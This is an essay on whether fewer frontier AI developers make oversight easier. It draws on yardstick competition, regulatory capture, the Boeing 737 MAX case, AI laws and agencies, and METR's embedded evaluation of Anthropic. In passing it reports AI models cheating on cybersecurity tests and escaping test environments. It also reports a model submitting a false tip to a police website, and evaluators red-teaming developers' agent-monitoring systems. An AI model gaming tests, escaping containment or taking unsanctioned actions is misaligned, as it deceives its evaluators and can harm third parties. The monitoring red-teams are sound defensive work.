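A regulator that deals with only one company has trouble knowing what to expect of it. The economist Andrei Shleifer offered a solution in 1985, which he called yardstick competition. A regulator that sets prices for a local monopoly, such as a water company, doesn't know how cheaply the company could operate, and the company has little reason to reveal it. Shleifer's regulator therefore bases each firm's price on the costs of similar firms elsewhere:

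price for one firm = total unit costs of the other firms / (n − 1),

where n is the number of firms. A firm that cuts its own costs keeps the savings, because its price depends only on the others. A firm that wastes money can't pass the bill to its customers.

A safety regulator can make the same kind of comparison. If one developer claims that nobody can stop agents from escaping a test environment, but three others have stopped theirs, the regulator can demand that the first do the same. Britain's AI Security Institute could tell that cheating on cybersecurity tests was an industry-wide problem because it had caught models from several developers doing it.

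Only a few firms are necessary for this. Suppose chance makes each developer's measured rate of incidents vary with a standard deviation of σ. The gap between one developer's rate and the average of the others then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(1 + 1/(n − 1)).

Suppose a regulator compares each developer with the average of the others. If developers vary independently with standard deviation σ, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41σ with two developers, 1.15σ with four and 1.01σ with forty. The regulator therefore loses little precision when the number of developers falls from forty to four. With two, it can see that they differ but not which one is unusual, and with one it has nothing to compare.

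The comparison fails if all the firms have the same fault or, like the German carmakers, agree not to outdo one another.

### Influence and dependence

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want, because each firm has a great deal at stake while the cost to each member of the public is small. This classic account of regulatory capture suggests that concentration makes the problem worse. If weakening a rule is worth $1 billion to an industry, a sole developer would gain the whole amount and could rationally spend almost as much on lobbying. Each of ten equal developers would gain only $100 million, and would prefer that the other nine paid for the lobbying.

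Rivals may also lobby against each other. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. A New York legislator has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken state proposals for audits. Legislators who hear from both sides can learn from each what the other would prefer to leave out.

David Sacks fears the reverse, that Anthropic wants strict rules that only it could easily meet. This is close to Stigler's own view that established firms use regulation to keep newcomers out. Amodei replied, according to Kahn, that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. That is a good answer for most start-ups, but a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

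A regulator also needs to be able to shut a developer down. If leaving a suspect model running for another month carries a 2 percent chance of a $500 billion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion. If customers can switch to a rival, a month's shutdown might cost the economy $1 billion, and the regulator should order it. If there is no rival and the shutdown would cost $40 billion, the regulator probably won't. A sole developer would know this and have less reason to obey the regulator.

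Having several developers doesn't help a country much if they all answer to another government. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Kahn reports that the British government has since begun to assess what losing the best American models would cost its economy.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Amodei wants to model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Aviation is also a good test of whether regulators can oversee a few companies better than many. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners, so the FAA has only one big domestic airliner manufacturer to oversee.

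In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor led a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. An FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA had known too little about the MCAS flight-control software to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development but hadn't explained this clearly in its documents to the people who needed to know.

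The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay that Boeing itself classed as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 survey of employees in that role, 39 percent of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

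The FAA therefore lacked a good view of what Boeing was doing, even though Boeing was the only large manufacturer it had to supervise. The agency depended on Boeing for expertise, and its managers were too ready to accept Boeing's judgement. Boeing and Airbus also raced each other, even though they were the only two competitors. The committee blamed part of the failure on Boeing's hurry to match the Airbus A320neo. Boeing had also promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down MCAS.

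After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the plane, but the agency let it keep flying. China grounded it the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the United States the day after that. The FAA, the regulator closest to Boeing, was among the last to act, which suggests that having several regulators can matter as much as the number of firms.

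Still, the FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months. Airlines had other aircraft to fly, so the country could do without the MAX. Regulators would find it harder to suspend a developer's AI model if it had no close substitute.

The case doesn't show that the FAA would have done better with ten manufacturers, and supervising that many would have taken even more engineers. Flying is extremely safe by most standards, so AI regulation that worked as well as the FAA usually does would be a great improvement. In December 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over which of the manufacturers' employees act on its behalf and prohibited their managers from interfering with them.

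### The laws and agencies so far

AI regulators have less power than the FAA. The three main laws on frontier models mostly require developers to assess their own risks and disclose what they find, and none requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
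| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same group | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Those offering a model above 10^25 operations in the EU | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if higher |

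These thresholds already partly limit how many developers regulators must oversee, as concentration is supposed to do. SB 53's heaviest duties probably apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and to few others. The European threshold is ten times lower and has no minimum revenue, so it covers more companies, presumably including France's Mistral. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. A regulator can therefore limit its caseload by choosing the threshold, even if the industry doesn't consolidate.

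A low threshold gives regulators more work, and a high one may miss a cheap model with a dangerous ability copied from an expensive one. The fines vary even more than the thresholds. At Anthropic's November 2026 rate of sales, a $1 million fine would equal about six and a half minutes of sales, while a fine of 3 percent of annual sales would be about $2.4 billion.

The agencies that would do the checking are small:

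| Agency | Resources | Can it force a developer to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million from Congress for its predecessor (2024) | No, it was set up to work through voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff (2025) | Yes, it can demand documents, test models and order their withdrawal |

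The European office has the strongest powers, but its staff also handle policy, research funding and the rest of the AI Act, so only some of them can evaluate models. The British institute has more technical experts but no legal right to access developers' unreleased models. Amodei credits a US executive order with moving incrementally towards a greater role for government.

Private money has grown faster than public budgets. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though donors may spread the money over several years. That is seven times what Congress gave the American centre's predecessor in 2024. METR also works with the British institute, gives technical assistance to the European office, and has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If METR overlooks a risk, several governments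 and developers could overlook it too.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

Anthropic has let outsiders see more than most developers have, so its record suggests how much voluntary access can achieve. It publishes risk reports and lets METR review parts of them. METR (2026) agreed in May that the model in the February report was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its more important finding was that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

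The terms of access then improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. On 15 October, five days before the review was published, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get employee-like access.

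Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto but kept the right to remove some sensitive information.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected for its study of research speed, which began in August. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most of its employees could start using them. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the model is announced. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

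Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa notes that METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private estimate was just below two. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have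 been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because that factor was part of Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic chose the threshold, measured itself against it and decided how to word the result. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

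SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's wording may well meet that standard, but a prosecutor who had only the public version would not know there was anything to ask about.

Developers also miss some incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, and Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam, so the tip seems to have done little harm. The delay is more worrying, because Anthropic would have been just as slow to respond to a more harmful incident that it hadn't detected.

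The new reporting deadlines wouldn't have helped much. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a false tip that hurt nobody probably isn't a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Monitoring that catches such actions as they happen would work better.

### Licensed testers and embedded evaluators

Amodei proposes mandatory tests for every model above a threshold of computing power. A qualified third party would test for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release if the risk was unacceptable, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

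Sacks objects that models would wait in long queues for approval while China, which wouldn't adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. The worry is reasonable, since new models overtook Claude Opus 5.5 within three weeks in autumn 2026 and METR's study took eleven weeks. But METR studied a whole company, and a standard test of one model should be much quicker. The length of the queue depends on the number of models and testers, so even a few developers could create a long one if each released a model every month.

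Private testers might also be lenient to keep their customers, as New York's garages were. This could be a bigger problem with few developers, because a testing company with four customers loses a quarter of its business if one leaves, while one with forty loses a fortieth.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. The same rules could work for AI with any number of developers, although random assignment is weaker if each tester knows it will soon test the same four companies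 again.

Embedded evaluators would see how a company trains and uses its models, which a test before release can miss. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not one, because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

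The complaint about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time. The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports and published an estimate of the company's acceleration that caused considerable alarm. Some of METR's work also produces the kind of comparison Shleifer had in mind. In 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. METR then sent a staff member to do the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

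More companies have since promised outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September six AI firms signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The standards are voluntary, and according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". A ten-person board could supervise the evaluators but couldn't do their work.

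Amodei went further in November and listed embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. Mowshowitz reports, with approval, that Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Such a law would address Gyges's main complaint, since a developer could no longer send the evaluators away.

Rivalry makes part of this oversight harder because it gives developers a reason to redact what they publish. Anthropic justified redactions by the need to keep secrets from competitors. A sole developer wouldn't have that excuse, but a company with ten close rivals could use it for almost anything. The government could still read the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena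 Anthropic for what it knows.

Evaluators without a legal right of access also need more than one developer to work with. If Anthropic shut METR out, METR could continue at OpenAI, and its reports on OpenAI would keep some pressure on Anthropic. If there were only one developer, every evaluator would know that the developer could end its work on frontier models by revoking its access.
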